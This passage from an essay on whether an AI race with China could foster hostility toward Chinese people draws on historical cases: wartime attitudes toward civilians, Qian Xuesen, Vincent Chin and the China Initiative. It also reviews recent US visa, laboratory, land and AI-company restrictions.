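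Almost seventy years later, Valentino repeated the 1945 question about the atomic bombs, and only 2.5% wished that the United States had dropped many more. He thinks this is partly because Americans have become more humane and partly because they had less at stake, since recent wars have killed far fewer American soldiers.

### Killing Iranian civilians to save soldiers

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested what Americans would accept if the stakes were high again, using an invented war with Iran that resembled the one with Japan. Participants read a news story, which later researchers adapted and reproduced for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). In the story, Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 sailors, the usual figure for American deaths at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the president can either continue toward Tehran,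 with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or bomb the city of Mashhad to force a surrender.

Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56% of participants in the original experiment preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the invasion. When conventional bombing would kill the same number, 67% preferred it. About 60% said they would approve of the nuclear strike if the president ordered it, whether it killed 100,000 people or two million. As in the experiments on Iraq, the number of foreign deaths made little difference to approval.

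In a summary of the work, Sagan writes that the prospect of killing more civilians seemed to make people more likely to describe the bombing as retribution and to see the victims as complicit. If so, people may agree to harm foreigners without first despising them, and find reasons afterwards.

But the result depends heavily on the choices people are offered. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated part of the experiment for *The Stopping Power of Norms*. UMass Amherst reports that when people could answer in their own words, most rejected both the bombing and the ground war, and suggested negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Over 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. Asking people to think about law and ethics first made them much less likely to approve of bombing the city. One of the researchers wrote in *Americans Are Shockingly Willing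 to Kill Civilians?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) that such prompts reversed the original finding on conventional bombing.

The order of the questions also affected views of the law. People who had just considered the Iran scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. A frightening scenario with only two choices can apparently change what people think the rules are. This matters for the AI contest because describing it as a race often leaves only two choices as well, winning or living under Chinese domination.

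The 2026 study shows how much support depends on danger to one's own side. Its 2,957 American participants read a story about a ground war in which 100 to 40,000 more Americans would die, or a version that gave no expected losses. Support for the strike killing 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when no losses were given to 50% when 40,000 soldiers would die. Across the whole study, participants chose the ground war about 70% of the time.

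When the expected death toll was 20,000, as in the original experiment, 46% preferred the smaller nuclear strike. The figure in 2015 was 56%, but the new study recruited participants through a paid survey site and balanced them by party, so the difference doesn't prove that Americans have become less willing to support a nuclear strike.

The study also comes close to the test for moral exclusion in the jobs example, which raises the foreign loss until someone's answer changes. When 100 American soldiers were at risk, 21% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 23% preferred one that would kill two million, so twenty times as many deaths made no difference. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, support fell from 50% for the smaller strike to 36% for the larger one, so some people did respond to the number of civilian deaths.

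Later, the researchers showed participants both strikes side by side. Either would save the soldiers, so the larger one meant 1.9 million more Iranian deaths without saving any more Americans. Among people who had previously seen only the larger strike, support for it fell from 27.6% to 5.1%. Most of its supporters switched to the smaller strike, which suggests that they gave Iranian lives some weight and had found the numbers hard to judge without a comparison. The 5% who still wanted the larger strike look more like the Americans of 1945 who wanted more atomic bombs, though a few may have thought it would end the war more reliably.

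Offering both strikes also raised total support for a nuclear attack from 27.6% to 40%, because some people who had preferred the ground war now saw killing 100,000 civilians as the moderate option. One participant called that option "kind of like a bargain". In the same way, a proposal to ban all Chinese visitors could make a ban on Chinese students look mild.

### What the AI contest has and lacks

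The biggest difference is that China and the United States are not at war, whereas all three cases of hostility at home began with a war or an attack. Anti-German feeling was stronger where more local men had died, and support for killing Iranians rose with the number of soldiers at risk. A warning about lost AI leadership is much less vivid than a list of the dead in a local newspaper. The threat messages in the experiments on Asian Americans had small effects, as one would expect from a contest without casualties.

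The legal powers also differ. In both world wars, the US government arrested enemy citizens under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which requires a declared war or an invasion. That limit is weaker than it looks, because Donald Trump invoked the act without a declared war in March 2025, against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang.

The AI contest shares other conditions with 1942. Strangers can identify Chinese Americans by appearance, or think they can, and people can still draw on old prejudices against Asians. Neither condition is necessary for hostility, since German Americans faced it even though they had been popular and could blend in. The two conditions are also not enough to cause mass removal. Chinese Americans faced many of the same prejudices as Japanese Americans in 1942, but China was an ally, and Congress repealed the ban on Chinese immigration the next year. Visibility and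 prejudice seem to matter most once a group's ancestral country becomes the enemy. They then make it harder for people to escape suspicion by changing their names or moving away.

Officials already warn about Chinese spying and theft. Some of those warnings are accurate, as were reports that Japanese consular officers had spied in Hawaii. Knox wrongly blamed a whole population for what a foreign government's agents had done. An official can accuse Beijing of stealing AI models without repeating his mistake. If a senior figure does repeat it, the aftermath of Pearl Harbor suggests that a quiet correction in a written report will not be enough.

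An AI contest might also last longer than a war. German Americans recovered their standing about a decade after the armistice, but an AI race has no agreed end point and may never formally end. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a "supreme emergency", in which an unimaginably terrible defeat is imminent, can excuse attacks on civilians. He thought Britain faced one only between its retreat from Dunkirk in 1940 and Pearl Harbor. According to Bunk's excerpt, British bombers could not hit German cities effectively until 1943, and the bombing went ahead even though the emergency had passed. People who believe that AI dominance will decide national survival could claim an emergency for years.

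A war over Taiwan or a cyberattack that killed Americans could suddenly create the condition most clearly missing. The government's earlier preparations would then matter a great deal. Before Pearl Harbor, the FBI drew up lists of foreign residents to arrest, including Japanese-language teachers and Buddhist clergy. Agents began the arrests as soon as the attack came, and by 10 December they had detained nearly everyone they had planned to.

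## What happened when the rival was a technological competitor and there was no war?

The AI contest is not a war, so it has less in common with Pearl Harbor than with the times when Americans feared that another country would take or surpass their technology. The earliest of these, the case of the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, became a wartime case almost as soon as it began.

### Qian Xuesen and the Red Scare

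Qian left China for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1935, then moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he earned his doctorate in 1939. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which developed rockets for the US Army during the Second World War. In 1945 the US government trusted him enough to send him to Germany, with the temporary rank of colonel, to question Hitler's rocket engineers. By 1949 he was a Caltech professor and had applied for American citizenship.

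On 6 June 1950, during the Red Scare, the Army withdrew Qian's security clearance. The FBI believed he had belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the late 1930s, which he denied. In the previous ten months the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, Mao Zedong's Communists had won China's civil war, and Senator Joseph McCarthy had begun accusing the State Department of harbouring Communists. Nineteen days after Qian lost his clearance, North Korea invaded the South, and by November Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other.

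Qian could not do much of his research without a clearance, so he decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, because he knew too much about rockets. For five years he had to stay within Los Angeles County, under surveillance, while he went on teaching at Caltech. He sailed in September 1955, after American and Chinese diplomats had negotiated in Geneva over citizens who wanted to go home, and after China had freed captured American airmen.

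The next year China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy. China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, the US Navy's under-secretary in 1950, called driving Qian out of the United States "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China would probably have built missiles without him, since Soviet engineers supplied designs and training in the 1950s and other scientists had also come home from the West. But few people in China knew how to run a large rocket programme, and Qian had helped to build one.

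The Red Scare ruined many white scientists too, but Qian was easier to expel because American law had long kept Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his clearance in 1954, but he could not be deported because he was born in New York. Qian was still a foreigner after fifteen years in the country, and the bar on citizenship had been in force for the first eight of them.

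The Korean War complicates the comparison with AI. Qian lost his clearance before the war began, so the war can't explain that, and the restrictions on him outlasted the July 1953 armistice by two years. Without the war, though, the government might have let him leave in 1950. For peacetime, his case is good evidence only that officials will take away a foreign-born scientist's work on thin suspicion. We can learn little from it about what ordinary Americans thought of Chinese people.

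### Japanese cars, Japanese chips and Vincent Chin

Japan in the 1980s is a cleaner test because it was an ally that hosted American troops, and hardly anyone expected a war. By 1980 Japanese companies were selling about a fifth of all new cars in the United States, and in the recession that followed, autoworkers smashed Toyotas with sledgehammers for the cameras. Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports. By 1986 its companies were also selling more computer chips than American companies did, which worried the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. The Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics in 1987, and that summer members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools.

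Some of the alarm was specific to Japan rather than about foreign ownership in general. Officials opposed the sale of the chipmaker Fairchild to Fujitsu, a Japanese company, although Fairchild already belonged to the French-controlled company Schlumberger. There was an economic reason to treat the two differently, because Japan was a much stronger competitor in chips than France.

In June 1982 Vincent Chin, a 27-year-old Chinese American draftsman, was celebrating his upcoming wedding at a strip club near Detroit. He got into a fight with Ronald Ebens, a supervisor at a Chrysler plant, and Ebens's stepson Michael Nitz, who had lost his job in the car industry. A dancer later testified that Ebens had blamed people like Chin for putting Americans out of work. After the fight, the two men searched for Chin. When they found him, Nitz held him while Ebens beat him with a baseball bat. Chin died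 four days later.

Ebens and Nitz pleaded guilty or no contest to manslaughter, and a judge gave each of them three years' probation and ordered each to pay $3,780. In 1984 a federal jury convicted Ebens on a civil rights charge, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. An appeals court overturned that conviction, a second jury acquitted him in 1987, and neither man went to prison for the killing.

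Chin was of Chinese descent and had nothing to do with Japan, so if the dancer remembered correctly, Ebens judged him by his appearance. But Ebens always denied a racial motive, and the second jury did not find one proved. A single killing can't show whether such attacks were becoming more common, and the federal government didn't start collecting national figures on hate crimes until the 1990s.

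The sentence may be better evidence of moral exclusion than the killing. The killers were drunk and had been in a fight, but the judge had time to think and still decided that beating a man to death did not warrant prison. No prosecutor attended the sentencing, so the judge heard only the defence, which partly explains the leniency. Asian Americans of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Filipino descent, who had mostly organized separately before, responded by campaigning together for a federal trial.

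### Does it matter that the hostility faded?

Japan's stock market crashed in 1990, and its economy stalled soon afterwards. American chipmakers regained the lead within a few years. Americans' opinion of Japan was at its worst in the early 1990s, after the boom had ended, and had largely recovered by the end of the decade. Opinion of German Americans took about as long to recover after 1918, but that recovery followed a war that killed more than 100,000 American servicemen.

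This recovery counts against one version of the worry about AI, that a few years of hostile talk will permanently shrink people's concern for foreigners. Americans heard for more than a decade that Japan was going to take over their economy, but most of them did not stay hostile to Japan. The hostility seems to have depended on the belief that Japan was winning, much as the resentment in Ralston's experiment followed stories of American decline.

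The Japanese case is less reassuring about China. Americans stopped fearing Japan after it fell behind, but no policy had guaranteed that it would, and China may not. Japan was also a democracy and an ally, and its carmakers had opened factories in Ohio, Tennessee and Kentucky that employed thousands of Americans. Chinese AI companies have nothing comparable. McInerney would add that the old images of Asia did not disappear and that Americans have since applied them to China. If so, a survey about Japan in 2000 would have missed them.

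The recovery in public opinion does not undo what happened to particular people. Chin's mother, Lily, moved back to China in 1987, after the acquittal. There is little sign that dislike of Japan lasted, but some of the harm was permanent if harm includes deaths, lost careers and families who leave.

### The spying was real

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the closest precedent, because the rival was China and much of the concern was about advanced technology. The initiative responded to a real problem. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) documents 164 publicly known incidents of economic espionage against American companies between 1995 and 2024, and China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40%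 lower than they would otherwise have been. Companies that were targeted unsuccessfully had no such losses, which is good evidence that the thefts caused the damage.

Beijing's agents also targeted people of Chinese descent. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech he gave as head of the department's National Security Division, Olsen (2022) described a Chinese campaign to force emigrants to return. Agents had threatened one man's daughter on social media and brought his elderly father from China to warn him of what would happen to the family. A government that ignored such crimes would have failed Chinese immigrants too.

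According to Kao and Tadepalli, the Initiative was the first time the department had explicitly aimed its national security resources at one state. Congress had passed the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 partly because American officials suspected France of stealing secrets to build up its computer industry, but the department never created a similar initiative for France. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants under the act from 1997 to 2008 and 52% from 2009 to 2015. This shift was well under way before Americans began to talk about an AI race.

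### Prosecutions over paperwork

Prosecutors brought 77 cases under the China Initiative. Some were about stolen trade secrets, but several of the best-known ones accused professors of failing to tell a federal agency about a Chinese grant or post. Such charges didn't require evidence that any technology had been transferred. Prosecutors had some basis for this approach. China's Thousand Talents Program, which recruited scientists from abroad, had served as cover for some thefts, and a scientist who hides a foreign salary may be hiding other things.

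The China Initiative's results were poor. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) gives the Justice Department's figures for nearly three years of work: 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, none of which involved evidence of espionage or theft. Outside universities, the department obtained four convictions or guilty pleas from 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. Several cases were still open, so these rates were bound to change. But the FBI's director told Congress that year that the bureau had about 2,000 open investigations leading back to the Chinese government.

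In July 2021 the department dropped five cases against Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties on their visa applications. According to VOA's *US Dismisses Visa Fraud Charges Against Chinese Scientists*, a draft internal FBI analysis had questioned a main premise of the investigations.

The prosecution of Gang Chen, a Chinese-born MIT engineer and American citizen, did the most to discredit the Initiative. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021 for allegedly concealing ties to Chinese institutions in a 2017 grant application to the Department of Energy. The American Institute of Physics reported Chen's argument that prosecutors had failed to obtain and hand over evidence that the department did not expect him to disclose those activities. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year after the arrest, prosecutors told the court that they could no longer prove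 their case and dropped every charge. Chen called the 371 days in between "a living hell", in a statement quoted in Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

Other cases were reduced but not dropped entirely. Mondaq's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* reports that the day after the government dropped its case against Chen, it agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas, who pleaded guilty to one count of lying to the FBI. *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) reported that a judge had acquitted the Kansas chemist Franklin Tao of defrauding two federal agencies by hiding a part-time job at a Chinese university. In 2024, an appeals court threw out his remaining conviction, for making a false statement.

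Kao and Tadepalli cite an analysis in which 88% of the defendants it examined were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone doesn't settle whether the Initiative discriminated by ancestry, because China aimed much of its recruiting at scientists of Chinese origin, who would be overrepresented even in a fair investigation. The most famous person convicted, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, was white. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, a scholarly commentary, links the Initiative to a stereotype of Asians as very able but cold and untrustworthy. He and Xie's findings about trust make the link plausible, but a real test would compare how often the FBI pursued scientists of different ancestry who had broken the same disclosure rule.

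Olsen ended the Initiative in February 2022. He insisted that the department's target was the Chinese government, "not the Chinese people or those of Chinese descent", and that real security concerns had driven its work. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had encouraged the belief that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. His division would now supervise cases against academics. It would weigh whether the researcher had meant to deceive and whether security was at stake, and decide between prosecution and a civil or administrative remedy. Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him with "deep concern" about the decision.

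Olsen's distinction, like Wilson's assurance that he had no quarrel with the German people, was right and came from someone with authority. By the time he drew it, scientists of Chinese descent had been watching the department's actions for more than three years.

### Scientists who left, and scientists who kept quiet

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, just before and after Olsen's speech. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of that 45% said they feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American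 leadership in science.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The researchers ran the survey for a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest, and frightened people had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's effect. Respondents also feared anti-Asian hate and violence, which 65% gave as a reason for feeling unsafe, compared with 67% who cited government investigations. In the previous year, 83% had experienced insults outside work.

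Departures are harder to exaggerate. The published version of the study summarized in Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* used the addresses on scientific papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and then moved abroad. Of these scientists, 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 left in 2021. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%, and total departures rose by 75% after the Initiative began.

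The Initiative did not cause all of that increase, because departures had been growing for years as China built laboratories and offered good salaries. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, which means that departures had been growing by nearly 7% a year. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. By this rough calculation, events after 2018 account for at most about 800 of the 2021 departures, just under a third. Those events include a pandemic and a wave of anti-Asian abuse as well as the Initiative.

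Song-Chun Zhu, who ran an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of those who left. He now leads an AI institute at Peking University. Posts on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him home. Unlike Qian, Zhu was not forced to leave, and China had a lot to offer him.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used comparison groups to try to isolate the effect of political tension. It drew on online CVs and publication records, and inferred ethnicity from names. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and, if they came, 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States published 8% to 11% less, relative to their comparison group, and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Researchers in China who had relied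 on American science saw little or no decline in output.

Many of these effects began around 2016, two years before the Initiative. They also extended to people whom prosecutors had little reason to suspect, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese given names, who are probably Chinese Americans. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that scientists were reacting to perceived hostility more than to any rule. This is an inference, since nobody asked the scientists why they had moved or published less. But it explains the pattern better than fear of prosecution alone, and the pattern is some of the strongest evidence of spillover outside wartime. AI-race talk can't have caused it, though, because there was hardly any in 2016.

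In a separate campaign, the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, asked universities in August 2018 to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known inquiries covered at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases involved China. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After 2018, those with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than otherwise expected, and citations of their work fell by 10.1%.

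Jia and colleagues interpret the fall in citations as a loss of scientific influence. Flynn and colleagues' results suggest that citations fell partly because scientists in China began to cite American research less. Americans with Chinese co-authors probably had more readers in China to lose, so their citations could have dropped even if their work was as good as before. The 2.1% fall in papers doesn't depend on citations, but it is small. It began in 2019, so the pandemic did not start it.

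In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked with other foreigners. After the tensions began, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year. Non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors also lost funding, so part of the penalty was for collaboration rather than ethnicity.

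Many scientists protected themselves by changing subject, as Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. This generally reduced the loss of funding. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit for Asian scientists, but that group was smaller and the result could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the strategy failed them. The funding figures also don't show whether agencies turned people down or people stopped applying. Many scientists in Xie's survey wanted to avoid federal grants, so a good part of the loss may have come from scientists deciding, out of fear, not to apply.

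### Suspicion without camps

This was far milder than the wartime removal of 120,000 people from the West Coast. The China Initiative produced 77 cases, and Xie and colleagues put the number of academic scientists openly under investigation at about 150. Chinese Americans who drove lorries or ran restaurants had little to fear from the initiative. In the 1980s the government put tariffs on Japanese goods but left Japanese Americans alone. The violence against them was scattered and came from private citizens.

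The courts also did better than in the Korematsu case. Judges examined the evidence against individual scientists, and several cases failed. The department ended the Initiative after little more than three years, whereas Japanese Americans waited more than four decades for an apology. Even so, scientists who won in court could still lose a year of their lives and their laboratories.

Because there were so few prosecutions, most of the harm came from fear among people who were not prosecuted. A scientist who had done nothing wrong could read about Chen and decide not to apply for a grant, not to answer an email from Shanghai, or not to come to America at all. These decisions would not show up in a list of detainees or an opinion poll, and they are hard to reverse. *Pandora's Box*, an article on the politicization of health research, reports that six years after the inquiries began, an NIH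 director acknowledged that Asian American researchers "may feel targeted and alienated" and promised to repair relations, but some of the scientists were not convinced.

Private companies behaved differently. Kao and Tadepalli found that companies targeted by Chinese espionage hired as many Chinese graduates with advanced scientific degrees as before. These companies' employment of Asian scientists did fall slightly more than their employment of other scientists, which the researchers attribute to better job offers elsewhere. Because they compared these companies with others, they would have missed any suspicion that spread to all employers at once. Still, the managers with the most reason to resent Chinese espionage do not seem to have held it against Chinese job applicants. Flynn and colleagues cite other research finding that skilled Chinese immigrants in private companies put in more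 effort as tension grew, perhaps because they felt they had something to prove.

In these cases without a war, exclusion came mostly from officials and a few violent men, not from public demand for it. That fits Wæver's early view that elites can make something a security matter by declaring it one. It also means that a change of officials can bring the exclusion back without any change in public feeling. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reported that by June 2026 immigration lawyers and activists were accusing the Trump administration of stepping up its targeting of Chinese scientists.

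## Whom has the AI contest already shut out?

In 2025 and 2026, American officials, Chinese officials and AI companies adopted or proposed many measures that keep people out of universities, laboratories, markets or whole countries. Most of the American measures would probably exist without an AI race, because they grew out of immigration politics or older fears of spying. The measures that cite AI come mostly from AI companies, Beijing and a group of senators.

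The measures also differ in whom they target. Some punish conduct, such as stealing files. Others apply to people based on their employer, which can include a university or a company's owner. A nationality rule treats a Chinese dissident and a Party official alike, and suspicion based on ancestry affects people who have never held a Chinese passport.

| Date | Measure | Target | Was AI a stated reason? |
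|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Beijing reportedly advises AI leaders not to visit the US | Employer | Yes |
| May 2025 | US plan to revoke Chinese students' visas | Nationality | Not by name |
| Sept 2025 | Texas limits on buying land | Country of residence | No |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic ban on Chinese-controlled companies | Ownership | Yes |
| Jan 2026 | Senators' call for a ban at US national laboratories | Nationality | Yes |
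| Feb 2026 | Limits on foreign researchers at a US standards agency | All foreigners, with China in the first group for review | No |
| Mar 2026 | Energy Department order on nuclear sites | Nationality | No |
| Apr 2026 | Spying accusation against a Maryland legislator | Birthplace and ancestry | Yes, an AI bill |
| Oct 2026 | China's draft AI export controls | Technology | Yes |

### Student visas

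On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". The National Law Review's *State Department Issues 'Put America First, Not China' Visa Statement* (2025) reprints the full text, which is two sentences long and does not mention AI. Rubio did not define a critical field. Because he said "including", even a music student with no Party ties could not be sure of keeping her visa. BUILA, an association of British universities' international offices, estimated that there were about 277,000 Chinese students in the United States.

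According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration feared students would use their American education to help Beijing gain a competitive advantage. A State Department spokeswoman, quoted in Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (2025), defended keeping out people "who might pose a threat" to national security, a description that could fit almost anyone.

The policy lasted about two weeks in its original form. In June, after trade talks with China in London, Trump said that Chinese students were welcome. In August he said he would let in 600,000 of them, which angered many of his supporters, according to AP's *Trump saying 600,000 Chinese students could come to the US* (2025). The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported that the White House then explained he meant two years' worth of visas under existing policy. A trade deal would be a strange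 reason to admit these students if officials thought they endangered the country's survival. But the reversal doesn't show much concern for the students either. Trump called it a "business" move, and a government that admits students for their fees may stop admitting them when it no longer needs the money.

Proclamation 10043, an older rule that Trump signed in 2020, excludes more people. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. TIME reports that it led to about 1,000 revoked visas. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), adds that applicants from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and other universities have been refused. Some of these universities work closely with the Chinese armed forces, so the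 rule has a clearer security purpose than Rubio's announcement. But it still penalizes a researcher for attending a university she may have chosen at 18. The rule also predates most talk of an AI race.

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further, with bills to stop all student visas for Chinese nationals. The Wire China (2025) cites research on roughly 55,000 Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and technology between 2000 and 2015, about 90% of whom were still in the United States in 2017. A ban in those years would have kept out about nine people who stayed for each one who left. These graduates arrived before relations worsened, and more of today's students may go home, but the share who stay would have to fall greatly before most of the benefit went to China.

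Chinese student numbers have fallen, though the AI contest seems to explain little of the fall. 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026) reports figures from Open Doors, an annual American count of foreign students. In the 2025–26 academic year, 254,458 Chinese students were in the United States, 4.3% fewer than a year earlier and 31.7% below the peak. But the number of Indian students fell by 6.5%, and Indian graduate students by 34.4%, although India is not the rival in this contest. The share of Chinese students who study mathematics or computer science rose to 23.3%, or about 59,000 people. If fear of Chinese AI were keeping many students out, that share would probably have dropped. However, the count responds slowly because it includes people who arrived years ago and graduates on temporary work permits.

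Other restrictions apply to foreigners of every nationality. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first application to work after graduation (凤凰网, *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国*, 2026). The month before, a federal court had blocked the department's four-year limit on student stays. By then the administration had revoked more than 300,000 visas of all kinds (CNA, *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas*, 2026). When the total stood at 175,000, the State Department said that most revocations were for criminal activity (Greene, *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas*, 2026). It would be wrong to attribute these revocations to the AI race.

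One recent US visa rule singles out Chinese journalists. In July 2026 the US government announced that they could stay for 90 days at a time and other foreign journalists for 240, PBS reports. Officials said they needed to vet visa holders better, and China warned that it might retaliate.

### Scientists in government laboratories

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, three of which work on nuclear weapons. In December 2024, before Trump returned to office, Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from certain nuclear facilities. *DOE O 142.3C* (2026), a department order dated 31 March, requires staff to apply this "absolute prohibition" before considering any request for access. AIP reports that Rubio, then a senator, wanted a similar ban at all 17 laboratories, but Congress did not adopt it. The case for protecting the weapons sites is strong. Chinese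 spies stole secrets about every deployed American warhead in the 1990s, according to a CIA finding cited by The Washington Times (2026).

In January 2026, AI became an explicit reason for proposing a wider ban. Trump had recently launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up AI development using the national laboratories. Eleven Republican senators asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to bar Chinese nationals from the laboratories altogether, calling China "our main competitor in the race for AI dominance" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They also described Chinese scientists at the laboratories as people who would hand over everything they knew (Office of Senator James Lankford, *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*). This is the clearest American case from these two years of politicians using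 the AI race to justify excluding people by nationality.

About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a second-hand figure in LatestLY. Wright had not imposed the ban by 23 June, when senators complained in a second letter that Chinese nationals still had access. In that letter, published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026), they cited about 1,900 short-term visits in the 2025 fiscal year, though one person can make several. A House bill would bar citizens of rival states unless the energy secretary decided that the benefits of access outweighed the risks, the Washington Free Beacon reports. Congress had already used its 2026 defence bill to add restrictions on people from the same four countries at Energy Department sites, according to The Washington Times (2025).

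Someone can defend the senators' ban without believing that every Chinese scientist is disloyal. Beijing can threaten a scientist's parents, and a 2017 law requires Chinese citizens to help their country's intelligence services. This is a serious reason to check who sees sensitive work. But Beijing can also threaten an American citizen's parents in Wuhan, so anyone who relied on this argument alone would soon be excluding people by ancestry. The argument also doesn't justify cutting off a Chinese physicist's access to research that her team intends to publish.

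The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement research agency, put limits on all its foreign researchers. Physics Today (2026) reported that a laboratory director had confirmed a three-year cap on their stays, including time they had already spent there. Sources told Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) that officials planned to review people from China and other "high risk" countries by the end of March and those from close allies by December. A separate risk matrix flagged ties to universities or military bodies in countries of concern. A Chinese researcher who had studied in Beijing could therefore face the cap, an early review and extra suspicion.

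NIST said it meant the programme for short collaborations, and it did not cite an AI race. NIST had about 4,100 visiting associates of all kinds at its two main sites. One outside scientist told Physics Today that some group leaders were losing eight or more people. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the policy would hurt American competitiveness, especially in new fields where industry relies on foreign talent.

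NASA went further in September 2025 and cut off Chinese citizens with valid visas from its buildings and computer networks. It said it was protecting its work. At the time, its acting head was talking about a race with China to the Moon.

Concern about Chinese access to research is bipartisan. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said the Chinese military must not be able to use American research, including "sensitive AI". At the same event, three federal science agencies described reviews that assess the risk of particular projects and partnerships. Such reviews can still treat Chinese partners unfairly, but they at least allow a Chinese scientist to pass.

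### Who may buy land

State land laws may affect far more people than the laboratory rules, though they have almost nothing to do with AI. American legislators have introduced at least 525 bills on foreign land ownership since 2021, and 63% of them would restrict Chinese citizens, according to the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization. *Geopolitical tensions fuel bias concerns* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, quotes an American civil rights advocate who cites these figures. It also reports that about 28 states had passed such laws by May 2026.

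Supporters usually argue that a hostile government could use land to spy on military bases or control food supplies. China Daily replies that entities tied to China own only about 0.03% of American farmland, while Canadians own 1.2%. These figures are a good answer to the fear about food, but they do little to answer the fear about spying, since a single plot beside an airbase could be enough.

The reason for extending a ban to ordinary houses is less clear. The Texas law, in force since September 2025, applies to people whose permanent home is in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and exempts American citizens and permanent residents. Its text does not restrict buyers by ancestry, but an estate agent who is unsure of the law might turn away a Chinese American buyer to be safe. No published count shows how many people have lost a purchase because of these laws.

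### What AI companies did

AI companies have stated their reasons more openly than governments. Anthropic already kept its models out of China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies more than 50% owned by firms based in China or other unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to train their own (distillation). An executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI blocked developers in China in 2024.

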